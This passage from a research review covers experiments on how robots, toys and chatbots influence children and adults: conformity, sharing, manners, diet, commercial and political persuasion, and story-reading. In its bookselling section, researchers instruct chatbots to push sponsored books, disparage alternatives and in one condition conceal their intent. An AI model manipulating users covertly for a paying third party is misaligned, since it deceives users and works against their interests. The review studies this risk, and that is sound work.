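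Older students can also give way when a robot argues with them. In *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026), 22 Swedish students with an average age of 16.5 worked on a three-part geometry problem with a talking robot head. The robot cooperated on the first two parts. On the third, it insisted that one angle was four times the size of another, when it was twice the size. All the students had recently studied the relevant theorem, and 21 of the 22 had shown that they knew the correct approach before the robot disagreed.

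Three students accepted the robot's answer immediately. The robot then gave the other 19 up to six arguments, and 11 of them accepted its answer while eight did not. One of the two experimenters in the room secretly chose the robot's lines from a prepared list, so speech recognition errors did not weaken its arguments.

Some of these students seem to have been persuaded. When asked afterwards whether the robot had persuaded them, the 11 who came to agree with it averaged 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.22 for those who kept disagreeing. But González-Oliveras and colleagues warn that students may have agreed without being convinced, for example to end the discussion. Students who rated their own mathematical ability higher tended to resist more, and those who used AI more often tended to resist less. These patterns need testing in further research, because the sample was 22 volunteers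 from one class, 19 of them male. The study also had no comparison group in which a person made the same arguments.

### A doll that encourages disobedience

All these experiments measured conformity by the answers people gave. In *My Doll Says It's OK*, Williams, Breazeal and colleagues (2018) also tested whether a machine could get children to break a rule. They recruited 40 children aged four to ten and used My Friend Cayla, a commercial doll with the voice of a small girl. A researcher controlled what the doll said.

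The children first judged whether five acts were "OK" or "not OK". Two of the acts, teasing and hitting another child, concerned morality, and the other three concerned conventions, such as taking out a toy during snack time. Some children then played noughts and crosses with the doll and others with an adult. Both groups judged the acts again after hearing their partner call every act OK. A control group judged the acts twice without hearing a partner's opinion.

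Children in both the doll and adult groups changed more answers from "not OK" to "OK" than children in the control group, though the evidence was weaker for the doll (p = 0.048) than for the adult (p = 0.004). The adult's effect was significant only on questions about conventions, and the doll's only on moral questions. The doll's result is surprising because children usually hold more firmly to moral rules. Williams and colleagues suggest that some children were testing the doll to see how it would react. The result could also be due to chance, since the doll group had only 12 children and the researchers ran several tests.

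Next, the researcher gave each child a box containing a treat, asked the child not to look inside and left the room for up to five minutes. Once a minute, the child's partner encouraged them to look, at first only by mentioning a surprise and finally by telling them to look inside.

Eight of the 31 children who took part in this task opened the box early, six of them with the adult. Children waited an average of 3 minutes 51 seconds with the adult and 4 minutes 58 seconds with the doll, slightly longer than children in the control group. One boy told the doll, Cayla, that it was being very naughty, moved the box further away and explained that they had to wait.

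Only eight children did this task with the doll, so it might still tempt an occasional child. But the result fits the idea that adult authority matters. In the line task, an adult had presented the robots as fellow participants, whereas Cayla urged children to disobey an adult. The doll also sounded younger than most of the children, and Williams and colleagues think some treated it as a younger child who needed to learn the rules.

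What children said about the doll did not predict how they behaved. One boy rejected all of Cayla's answers and scolded the doll, then said it always told the truth. *Who will you imitate?* reports a similar mismatch among schoolchildren who played an imitation game with a Nao robot that sometimes made odd movements. The children said they copied the odd movements more than video recordings showed, perhaps because they thought the researchers wanted this answer. Questionnaires alone could therefore overstate a robot's influence.

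### Sharing

Agents can also influence children by example. *Can social robots affect children's prosocial behavior?* (Peter, Kühne and Barco, 2021) tested this with 61 children aged eight to ten. Each child took turns with a social robot to play four rounds of a game against a computer. After each round, the player could give away some stickers. The robot gave away many stickers in one condition and few in the other.

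Children who saw the generous robot gave away more stickers. The robot affected whether children gave any stickers only in the first round, but its effect on how many they gave was clearest in the last. The effect on amounts therefore outlasted the first impression, though four rounds of a game are too few to establish a habit.

Children who saw the generous robot also believed that more children share. The robot's example may therefore work by changing a child's idea of what is normal, so that the child gives more to fit in. The experiment does not prove this, because children who give away a lot may decide afterwards that giving is common.

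Both groups watched a robot that gave something, so we can't tell whether the generous robot encouraged children to give or the less generous one held them back. A third group playing without a robot would have settled this, and a fourth, watching a generous person, would have shown whether a robot's example influences children as much as a person's.

A later experiment appears to test the same thing with younger children. Pang and Li (2024) assigned 159 five-year-olds to watch a video of a robot behaving well, a video of it behaving badly, or no video. The children then played the dictator game, in which they decided how to divide stickers between themselves and the robot, and the robot had no say. Those who had seen it behave badly gave it significantly fewer stickers than either of the other groups did.

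Children by this age already consider what a person is like before sharing with them, and Pang and Li conclude that they do the same with a robot. But because the robot itself received the stickers in this study, a child who gave less to a badly behaved robot may have been punishing it or copying its bad behaviour. If the child had divided the stickers with another child instead, punishing the robot would not explain a drop in sharing.

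The experiment is therefore evidence about how children treat robots, but only weak evidence that robots change how generous children are to people. Pang and Li also report no increase in sharing among children who saw the robot behave well, compared with those who saw no video. If children simply imitated the robot, those who saw it behave well might have shared more.

### Manners

Many parents worry that children who bark orders at a voice assistant will start speaking to people the same way. In *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021) looked for this carry-over by teaching 22 children aged five to ten a habit they could not have learned elsewhere.

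The children chatted with an animated character on a tablet while a hidden researcher supplied its words. The character explained that it sometimes began to speak very slowly and that saying "bungo" would remind it to speed up. After a few minutes its speech slowed, and it returned to normal when the child said the word. Fourteen children used "bungo" the first time this happened. The other eight needed one to three reminders.

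The children then had four more conversations in which the other speaker also slowed down but did not mention the word. They talked first to a second animated character, then to their parent, and then to a researcher they did not know. Finally, parents repeated the exercise at home and reported what happened by email. Three children missed the laboratory conversation with a parent because the parent forgot to slow down or did so too late.

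| Who spoke slowly | Children who said "bungo" |
|---|---|
| Second agent | 17 of 22 (77%) |
| Parent in the laboratory | 13 of 19 (68%) |
| Unfamiliar researcher | 4 of 22 (18%) |
| Parent at home | 11 of 20 (55%) |

Because "bungo" is a made-up word, every use of it could be traced to the agent, so it is clear that children learned the word even without a control group. Most of them also used it with a person.

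However, most children didn't say "bungo" to the researcher, and waited politely for each drawn-out question to end. Some seemed to notice something odd, because they smirked or exchanged looks with their parent, but they still kept quiet. This suggests that the agent hadn't simply trained children to say "bungo" whenever speech slowed down, since they would then have said it to the researcher about as often as to their parents.

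The children said the word to the agents in a matter-of-fact way, while 11 of the 13 who used it with a parent did so playfully. One girl smiled and told her mother, "You're not a robot, mama!" Several parents described the word as an inside joke. Two children in the laboratory were annoyed and told the parent to stop acting like a robot. The jokes and complaints suggest that children knew the word belonged to conversations with machines.

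The procedure may partly explain the gap between parents and the researcher. The researcher always came last in the laboratory, when children may have tired of the joke, and spoke slowly for only three questions. Children are also generally more careful with unfamiliar adults. It would have been useful to include a slow-speaking classmate, since children have less reason to be polite to a classmate and parents may worry just as much about how their children talk to other children.

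The experiment is also a poor guide to habits that develop slowly. The laboratory session lasted about 46 minutes, and the agent taught the word explicitly. A child who gives a smart speaker orders every day for years gets far more practice, without any explicit teaching. Leaving out "please" is also easier to carry over to conversations with people than saying "bungo", because it doesn't sound like something meant only for robots. Hiniker told the University of Washington that agents might still subtly influence children's wording or tone, although the results had made her more confident that children would distinguish devices from people.

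To test for slow change, researchers could randomly assign families to voice assistants that either require polite requests or accept blunt ones, then record after several months how the children speak to their parents, siblings and classmates. If the two groups spoke to people the same way, parents could worry less.

### Diet and exercise

Health programmes aim for lasting change, which single-session experiments can't measure. *Interactive Conversational Agents to Improve Dietary Behaviors for Health Promotion* (Amil, Gagnon and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on agents meant to improve people's diets. A search of five databases found ten studies, reported in 11 papers, each with between about 20 and 480 participants. Six of the papers were randomised trials. The programmes ranged from a single conversation to 12 months of use.

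The results for food were mixed. In one trial, people whose agent advised them on diet ate more fruit and vegetables than a control group, but their weight did not change significantly more over two months. In another, people who used an agent ate more fruit but not significantly more vegetables. A third study, in older adults, found no change in either. Results for protein, whole grains, sugar, salt and caffeine were mostly inconsistent or not significant.

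The most impressive figures come from a 12-week programme with a virtual coach called Paola. Participants followed a Mediterranean diet more closely, exercised about 110 minutes more per week, lost 1.3 kg on average and reduced their waist measurements by 2.1 cm. These are changes since the start rather than differences from a comparison group. People who sign up for a health programme have already decided to change, so some would have lost weight without Paola.

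In one trial, 69% of the people who used an agent said they had used its suggestions to improve their eating, compared with 66% of those who received patient information sheets, a difference that was not significant. If most of the benefit comes from the advice itself, an agent has to produce more change than a leaflet to justify its cost.

Keeping people interested was another problem. Participants in one 12-month programme logged in a median of six times. They had made progress towards changing their diets by six months, but the gains had shrunk by 12 months. Amil and colleagues list high dropout among the field's main weaknesses. It can make a programme look better than it is, because those who stay are probably the ones it is helping. However, one study kept 95% of its participants.

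This research provides little evidence about children. Ten of the 11 papers studied adults, and the other studied adolescents with an average age of 15. Most of the agents were animated characters and the rest were rule-based chatbots, so the results may not apply to chatbots based on language models either.

Children also control less of what they eat than adults do. A ten-year-old who is persuaded to eat more vegetables still depends on an adult to buy and cook them. One study in the review used agents that encouraged parents to think about how the family ate. Parents found this motivating, although complicated family relationships got in the way. For young children, an agent that talks to the parents may affect meals more than one that talks to the child.

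## Can agents change opinions and purchases?

People who sign up for a health coach want its advice, but an agent can also try to persuade people on behalf of someone else, such as a retailer or a political campaign. Nearly all the large experiments on this kind of persuasion have involved adults typing to chatbots based on language models. Very few comparable studies have involved children, so the adult results have to serve as a starting point.

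### Selling books to adults

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether a chatbot could steer shoppers towards products that a company had paid to promote. They recruited 2,012 adults in the United States who read e-books at least one or two days a week. Each participant received $2 for a session of about 11 minutes and chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, with an average price of $7.40. Participants could then keep the book or take $1 in cash instead. (The team later found that it could not send out e-books and paid people the price of the book, but nobody knew this during the experiment.)

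Each time a participant searched for books, the software randomly chose a fifth of the results to treat as sponsored. The sponsored books therefore suited people no better on average than the others, and someone choosing at random would have picked one about 20% of the time.

Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which showed its suggestions in a row they could swipe through. In one chat condition, the sponsored book came first but the chatbot described every book neutrally. In the other three, the researchers told the model to persuade people to choose sponsored books. For one of these groups, that was the only change. Another group also saw a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and those products had a "Sponsored" label. For the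 last group, the researchers also told the model to hide what it was doing.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model argues for sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Same, without labels, model hides its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

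The detection score is the share of the books each participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored, averaged across participants. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero.

Slightly more people chose a sponsored book when a chat listed those books first than when they used the search page, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the model's replies included arguments for the books, the share of people choosing one more than doubled. The five models did not differ significantly.

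The chatbot praised almost every sponsored book and played down the alternatives. It attached caveats or warnings to unsponsored books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones, and its descriptions of unsponsored books tended to be brief and flat. It rarely made up claims outright. Conversations in which the chatbot used these tactics more were more likely to end with a sponsored choice, but because it chose its own tactics, this link does not prove which of them worked.

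Most participants in every condition valued their chosen book at less than a dollar, since only 30% to 39% kept it when they could have a dollar instead. The differences between conditions were not significant. Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbot made people truly want the books it promoted, because those people gave up their books no more readily than others did. But it is probably easier to steer people between books they hardly want than between laptops or pension plans. When participants learned which books had been sponsored and could decide again, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in each of the three conditions with persuasion.

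### Why the label did so little

The label and warning together lowered the rate from 61.2% to 55.5%, which was not a significant drop. The team ran the labelled and concealed conditions in February, a few weeks after the first three, so participants were not randomly assigned to labelled or unlabelled chats. This makes the comparison slightly weaker than the others. Judging by the standard errors, the true effect could be anything from a decrease of about 12 percentage points to an increase of about one.

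Even a 12-point cut would leave most of the chatbot's influence in place. Compared with neutral descriptions, persuasion raised the choice of sponsored books by 34.4 points. The label removed

(61.2 − 55.5) ÷ (61.2 − 26.8) ≈ 0.17,

or about a sixth of that increase, and a 12-point cut would remove about a third.

On a search page, shoppers can see from a label that someone paid for a product's position, and they can scroll past it. In a chat, sponsorship also affects how the chatbot describes competing products, which carry no label. A participant who saw "Sponsored" on one book had no sign that the lukewarm description of the next was part of the same promotion. Some models presented sponsorship as a mark of quality. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels but didn't connect them to the chatbot's advice.

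When the model hid its intent, it persuaded fewer people because it toned down its sales talk. It was still far more effective than neutral descriptions, and only 14.6% of participants noticed any bias, compared with 22.3% when the model argued openly without labels. A company worried about its reputation might accept that trade-off. Salvi and colleagues propose stronger protections than labels, such as keeping recommendations separate from promotion or having outsiders inspect the model's instructions, but did not test them.

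### Political opinions

In the political experiments, participants rate a statement or a candidate from 0 to 100, and the effect is the difference in points between their ratings and those of a control group. A ten-point effect can come from many people each moving a little, so it does not mean that 10% of people changed sides.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies, with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The typical persuasive chatbot moved opinions by 9.4 points. The researchers estimate that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move them by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start.

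In a study published in Nature in December 2025, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether chatbots could sway voters before real elections. In the American experiment, 2,306 citizens talked to a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points towards Harris, while Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot moved just over two points towards Trump. Scientific American reports average shifts of about ten points in Canada and Poland, where the team tested about 1,500 and 2,100 people. Americans may have moved less because they already knew a lot about both candidates. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, so the effect could be different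 in a real campaign.

These studies don't show whether a skilled person would do just as well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with human persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. On political issues, chatbots moved opinions by about 13 points, elite competitive debaters by 8.3, professional canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary online workers by 4.7. The debaters, four of whom were world champions, had prepared in advance and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000.

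The same team also measured behaviour. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to a persuasive chatbot, a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity, or a chatbot that discussed something unrelated. Compared with the unrelated chat, the persuasive chatbot raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. These sums are small, but donations are better evidence of persuasion than slider ratings.

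### Facts, personalisation and accuracy

Chatbots seem to persuade mainly by giving people a lot of information. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight sets of instructions. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they told it only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than that basic instruction. Each extra checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. In the election experiments, when the researchers stopped the chatbot from citing facts, its effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland, according to Science in Poland.

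In the comparison with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues tested this more directly by making some chatbots write at the debaters' pace and length, about 55 words per message instead of 294. The number of checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and the chatbots' effect fell by 4.2 points. They then did no better than debaters who had spent about eight hours practising against the chatbot and studying its replies. This is strong evidence that the volume of text matters, but weaker evidence about facts in particular, because the restriction also made the chatbots slower and their arguments less detailed.

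In the 2025 experiments, tailoring political arguments to each participant made them only 0.43 points more persuasive on average. Some models had information about the participant's views, and some also had details such as age and party. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Personalisation may matter more in shopping, since a book recommendation depends more on personal taste than an argument about housing policy does. Participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the bookselling chatbot tied it to their own tastes, though that result is only a correlation.

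Overall, 81% of the claims in the 2025 conversations were accurate. But when the researchers told the most persuasive version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims. Telling another model to invent evidence did not make it significantly more persuasive.

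Participants were poor at detecting false claims. In the comparison with human experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether participants felt their partner had made things up (0.05). Accuracy therefore depends mainly on the people who build and instruct the chatbot.

People may be better at discounting a speaker they distrust. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), ChatGPT tried to talk people out of an economic misconception in three exchanges, and it was less persuasive when they perceived it as politically biased. Distrusting the chatbot might therefore protect shoppers better than a label on a product, but the bookselling experiment did not test a warning that the chatbot's advice as a whole was biased.

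### How long the effects last

A month after the first of the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. In the 2026 study, 2,782 participants rated the same issues again five to ten months after the political conversations. Among them, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about a seventh of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When participants had another chance to donate about four and a half months after the study's charity conversations, neither the chatbot nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

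A single conversation can therefore have a small effect that lasts for most of a year. Nobody in these experiments heard the same message from the same chatbot week after week. Repetition could sustain the effect, or people could grow tired of the message and stop listening.

### Conversation or content?

A chatbot might persuade because it converses, or because it presents more arguments than people would otherwise read. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a message written by the same model. However, the message was only 200 words long, and a nine-minute conversation has room for many more arguments, so the comparison does not separate the two effects. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for messages that interacted with people to encourage them to think.

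To separate the two effects, researchers have to give everyone the same arguments and change only the format. Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, did this with 43 people, mostly young adults recruited through a university. Each participant learned about either recycling or public transport from an essay, a chatbot or a text-based game where they played a character in a story. All three formats contained the same five arguments, each with a supporting fact. One such fact was that recycling aluminium saves up to 95% of the energy needed to make it new. People could not finish the chat or game until all five facts had come up.

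After the session, participants said whether it had changed their views. The table gives the share who reported an increase. Nobody reported a decrease. Participants also took a quiz the next day on what they remembered.

| | Essay | Chatbot | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| The topic is important | 29% | 79% | 14% |
| The action is effective | 57% | 69% | 36% |
| I intend to act | 29% | 29% | 21% |

Only the differences in importance were statistically significant, and the chatbot scored higher than both the essay and the game. Conversation seems to have made the topic feel more important without making people more willing to act on it. Many participants already recycled or used public transport regularly, which left little room for their intentions to change.

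The design suits the question, but the study is too small to settle it. Each format had only 14 or 15 participants. They judged how much they had changed instead of rating the topic on the same scale before and after, and someone who enjoyed a chat may feel persuaded by it. The content also differed somewhat between formats, because the chatbot could answer questions and elaborate on its five facts. A larger study could hold every format to the same number of words and observe what people do in the following weeks.

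Unlike an essay, a conversation can also add social influence. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, 480 Japanese adults typed to a chatbot that encouraged healthier eating. For three-quarters of them, a second chatbot joined as a fellow listener. When the second chatbot remained unconvinced, participants' attitudes improved by 0.36 points less on a five-point scale than with the persuader alone. However, it also raised doubts about the advice, so participants may have responded to its objections rather than its example. When the second chatbot was persuaded, attitudes did not improve significantly more than with the persuader alone, but it was more effective if it had first had a friendly chat with the participant.

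### Advertising to children through agents

No published experiment appears to have measured whether a smart speaker, robot, toy or chatbot can change what children want or buy. In one study, three robots led some children to give wrong answers in a line-judging task. The University of Plymouth reports that one of the researchers then asked what would happen if robots suggested products to buy. The study did not test this, because its task had nothing to do with products.

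The closest evidence concerns other kinds of persuasion. Williams and colleagues tested a talking doll that changed some children's judgements about right and wrong but did not get them to disobey an adult. González-Oliveras and colleagues tested a robot that persuaded most of a small group of teenagers to accept a wrong answer in geometry. Neither study shows how a child would respond to a toy recommendation, where there is no rule to break and no correct answer.

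The bookselling experiment could be adapted for children without asking them to spend money. An agent could show each child several unfamiliar toys of similar appeal, praise one picked at random, and let the child take one home. One comparison group would hear the agent describe all the toys neutrally, and another would hear a person make the same sales pitch. Before the agent's pitch, the researchers would tell some of the children that a company had paid for the praise. Parents would need to agree beforehand, and the researchers would have to explain the promotion to the children afterwards.

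### From adults to children

Agents may influence children more than adults, partly because children are worse at recognising advertising. Most cannot distinguish advertisements from other content until about age five, and need several more years to understand how and why advertisements try to persuade them, according to MediaSmarts' *Children and advertising*. QUT's *Brand display magnitude and young children's brand recognition* notes that researchers often attribute the vulnerability of children under eight to this lack of understanding. An agent makes advertising harder to recognise because it can recommend a product in the middle of a game or story, in the same voice as everything else.

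But recognising advertising may protect people less than this argument requires. The book buyers were adults who had seen advertisements all their lives, yet fewer than one in four noticed the unlabelled promotion, and labels did not help them much. If experience protects adults so little, children's lack of it may not make them much more vulnerable.

Children also know less than adults about most subjects, so they have fewer facts to counter an argument with. The comparison with human experts, which studied adults, offers some support for this. Chatbots outperformed human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more. That difference is modest, and children differ from adults in knowledge much more than those adults differed from each other.

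Chatbots' persuasive advantage with adults depended on long, dense messages that appeared almost instantly, which is a reason to doubt that the results carry over to young children. A child who cannot read would have to listen, and a 294-word reply takes about two minutes to speak at an ordinary pace. Few five-year-olds would listen to several replies that long. Even for adults, speech may be less persuasive than text. In *How Social Cues in Virtual Assistants Influence Concerns and Persuasion*, an experiment by Voorveld and Araujo with 180 people, participants found recommendations in text on a screen the most persuasive, ahead of those from a smart speaker. They were responding to imagined scenarios, so the result is weak evidence about real purchases.

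Children also buy little for themselves. QUT estimates that children can influence about 20% of family purchasing decisions in Western countries, but an adult usually has to agree. An agent could make a child want a toy that the family never buys, and the child's requests might still cause arguments at home. A fair test would therefore measure what children ask for as well as what their families buy.

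The adult figures could also be too low for children. They come from conversations of about ten minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot, whereas a child may talk to the same toy every day and think of it as a friend. The toy could influence the child through affection and repetition while offering hardly any facts, and we can learn almost nothing about this from the experiments with adults.

The adult results are a reasonable first guess for a 16-year-old, because teenagers can read long replies and many use the same chatbots as adults. Those results are a poor guide to how a talking doll would affect a four-year-old.

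## Do young children remember more when an agent talks with them?

Researchers have tested agents that tell young children stories far more often than agents that try to sell them things. In a typical experiment, an agent reads a picture book aloud or appears in a cartoon, stops now and then to ask the child a question, and replies to the answer. An adult then tests how much the child took in. The method comes from dialogic reading, in which an adult asks the child questions while reading a story aloud and responds to the answers.

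### Why questions and replies should help

In dialogic reading, the adult repeats four steps: asking about the story, judging the child's answer, adding to it, and having the child repeat the fuller version. For example, the adult might ask what the bears in a story broke. If the child says "a shell", the adult agrees, adds that it was their mother's blue seashell, and invites the child to say so. The child can answer some questions, like this one, from the text. Others require the child to predict what will happen, explain how a character feels, or think of something similar in their own life.

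An agent's questions should help because they direct the child to the important parts of the story and prompt the child to recall what they already know about them. The agent's replies give a child who has misunderstood a chance to notice and correct the mistake. Xu and colleagues, who ran the trial of the science cartoon *Elinor Wonders Why*, trace the idea to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that children can understand more with help from someone knowledgeable than they can alone. Another, simpler explanation is that the questions and replies repeat the main points.

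Research with parents suggests that both the questions and the feedback matter. Dong, Chow and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of dialogic reading elements on children's language development*, randomly assigned 364 Chinese kindergarteners and their parents to three groups for 12 weeks. In the first group, parents asked questions but gave minimal feedback. In the second, they used the full four-step sequence, and the third was a control group. Children in the first group did better than the control group in listening comprehension, Chinese character reading and the number of words they understood. Children in the second group did better still, and they also used more words and became more interested in reading.

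The evidence from the wider literature is less clear. Pillinger (2022) reviewed the research in *A story so far* and concluded that dialogic reading can improve many language skills in children under five, but that the field needs more rigorous studies. Lasting gains in general language ability are the least certain, and they tend to shrink or disappear when the comparison group also does something worthwhile, such as ordinary reading with a parent.

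### A smart speaker reads a story

Xu, Aubele, Vigil and colleagues (2022), in *Dialogue with a conversational agent promotes children's story comprehension via enhancing engagement*, tested whether an agent could take an adult's place in talking with children about a story. They analysed data from 117 children aged three to six at five childcare centres in middle-class areas. The team randomly assigned each child to hear the picture book *Three Bears in a Boat* from either a smart speaker (a Google Home Mini) or an adult experimenter, with or without dialogue.

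In the versions with dialogue, the reader stopped to ask nine questions. Six had answers in the text, and the other three required the child to infer or summarise something. The adult followed the agent's script, so both asked the same questions and explained the answers the same way. All the children had the printed book and turned the pages themselves.

The agent followed a script and sorted children's answers into categories, much as Elinor does. Xu, Wang and colleagues used pilot sessions with 20 children to improve the sorting (*Same benefits, different communication patterns*, 2021). For example, they had expected children to say that the weather in the story would turn stormy or windy, but many said it was scary, so the researchers updated the program to recognise that answer too.

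Straight after the story, an experimenter gave each child a ten-item test of new questions. Eight were about events or required an inference, and a child who could not answer one unaided could choose from three options for half the points. The child also had to put four pictures in order and retell where the bears had searched. The maximum score was 23. The table gives the average scores, with the number of children in brackets.

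| Reader | With dialogue | Without dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 11.6 (33) | 8.67 (27) |
| Adult | 11.2 (31) | 9.88 (26) |

Across both readers, dialogue raised scores by 0.51 SD, or about two points on the test, after adjustment for age, vocabulary and experience with voice technology. With a difference of that size, the average child in the dialogue groups would score higher than roughly 70% of the children who only listened.

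Much of this difference comes from the two groups that heard the agent. When Xu and colleagues compared the four groups in pairs, only children who heard the agent read without stopping scored clearly lower than the two dialogue groups. Those who heard an adult read without stopping scored in between, and did not differ significantly from any other group. An agent that only reads aloud may therefore be a poor substitute for a person who does the same, and some of the benefit of the agent's questions may come from making up for that loss. The trial was too small to confirm this, and the effect of dialogue did not differ significantly between the agent and the adult.

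### Is the agent as good as an adult?

Xu and colleagues conclude that an agent can replicate the benefits of dialogue with a person. After adjustment, children who talked with the agent scored 0.22 SD above the average for the whole sample, and those who talked with the adult scored 0.26 SD above it. The difference was not significant (p = 0.78).

But this doesn't prove that the two are equal. Each of those estimates has a standard error of 0.14, which measures how much the figure would typically vary if the researchers repeated the study with different children. The standard error of the gap between them is approximately

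√(0.14² + 0.14²) ≈ 0.20.

The plausible range, about two standard errors either way, is from 0.44 SD in the adult's favour to 0.36 SD in the agent's. An adult advantage of 0.44 SD would be nearly as large as the whole benefit of dialogue.

The 2021 paper shows how uncertain the estimate is. Its 90 children, in three groups, appear to be the same as those in three of the four groups above, since the group sizes and vocabulary scores match. With a slightly different marking scheme and analysis, Xu and colleagues found that children scored 0.20 SD lower with the agent than with the adult, instead of 0.04 SD lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. Because of the overlap, the two papers should count as one experiment.

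To show that an agent and an adult are equivalent, researchers would first have to decide how small a difference is too small to matter. If they chose 0.2 SD, the whole plausible range for the difference would have to lie within 0.2 SD of zero. That would take about four times as many children, or roughly 130 in each group, even if the agent and adult were exactly equal.

The adults in this trial were also not much like parents, because they were experimenters who kept to a script and avoided extending any conversation that the child started. A parent might do better by connecting the story to the child's own life, or worse by asking no questions.

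### Did talking cause the learning?

The researchers filmed the sessions, divided the recordings into five-second segments and noted when the child was talking. When the agent asked questions, children talked about the story in 13% of segments, compared with 3% when it only read aloud. With the adult, the figures were 18% and 9%.

In Xu and colleagues' statistical model, this extra talk accounted for just over a third of the difference in comprehension between the two agent groups. Off-topic talk was also associated with poorer comprehension. Children who heard an adult read without stopping went off topic in 4% of segments, compared with 1% for those who talked with the agent, perhaps because a person gives a child more reason to chat.

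The model can't show that talking caused the learning, because the researchers didn't assign children to talk more or less. They also chose these two measures because they correlated with comprehension in the same data, and they warn that this may have exploited chance patterns. More talk also doesn't always go with better understanding, since children talked about the story more with the adult than with the agent but understood it about equally well with both.

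An earlier robot experiment, *Flat vs. Expressive Storytelling* (2017), found a similar association. Children who answered more of the robot's questions recognised more of the new words in its story. The link appeared only among children who heard the robot's expressive voice, though the difference between voices narrowly missed significance. Here too, children who already had better language skills may simply have answered more questions.

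### Where human partners did better

Xu and colleagues found that children gave longer answers to the adult than to the agent, averaging 4.8 words against 4.0, although their comprehension scores were similar. The gap was widest on the harder questions, at 7.8 words against 5.8. Answers to the adult were also more varied and more relevant, but they were correct about as often. Children spoke slightly more clearly to the agent, perhaps to make sure that it understood them. The difference in length matters because parents and teachers use dialogic reading partly to give children practice in speaking, which the comprehension test did not measure.

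*Parent-led vs. AI-guided dialogic reading* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 67 children aged five to eight who were learning English as a foreign language. Some read an e-book with an agent based on a language model, which asked questions and gave hints, and the others read with a parent. The children who read with the agent understood the text better, but the two groups learned similar amounts of vocabulary and retold the story about equally well. Children who read with a parent showed more emotion and talked more about the story.

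The study compared an agent built to ask questions with traditional shared reading, in which parents had no similar guidance. It therefore does not show that a language model is better than a parent at dialogic reading. Many of these parents may also have been less comfortable reading in English than in their first language. To separate these explanations, researchers would need one group of parents trained in dialogic reading and another reading in their first language.

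Children in the agent group also paid more visual attention, but this may not be an advantage, because a child can watch a screen without being absorbed in the story. In the storybook trial, how long children looked at the book had almost no correlation with how well they understood it (0.02). The recordings showed children looking away from the page while they worked out an answer.

### Which children benefit?

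Supporters of reading agents often have in mind children whose parents lack the time, confidence or language skills to read with them. The first storybook trial was a poor test of whether agents help such children, because its participants were middle-class and half of them had larger vocabularies than 83% of American children their age.

*Chatbot dialogic reading boosts comprehension for Chinese kindergarteners with higher language skills* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024) used the same four-group design with 148 children from less well-off families in Beijing, who were nearly six on average. The chatbot's questions improved story comprehension and word learning, and its support was comparable to a person's. Children with stronger language skills gained more in comprehension, but age and reading ability did not affect the gain. If this holds elsewhere, reading agents could widen the gap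 between children with stronger and weaker language skills, which their designers hope to close.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot versus preservice teacher-led reading in primary schools*, assigned 127 Chinese primary pupils to read a plain text with a chatbot, with a trainee teacher or alone. The chatbot improved overall comprehension about as much as the trainee teachers did, and its group scored higher on inference questions. Pupils who began with weaker reading skills and less motivation benefited most.

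The two results may be compatible, because Cheng and colleagues found that language skills mattered, whereas Zhou and colleagues looked at reading skills. A kindergartener who can't follow a spoken question will gain little from it, but a schoolchild who reads poorly may understand spoken questions well. No one has tested this explanation directly, and differences between subgroups in samples this small often fail to replicate.

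Nearly all the participants in the trial of *Elinor Wonders Why* were Hispanic, and their command of English varied widely. Xu and colleagues found no significant evidence that the benefit of the responsive version depended on English skills, age or prior science knowledge, but they acknowledge that the sample was too small to detect such differences reliably.

### Questions or replies?

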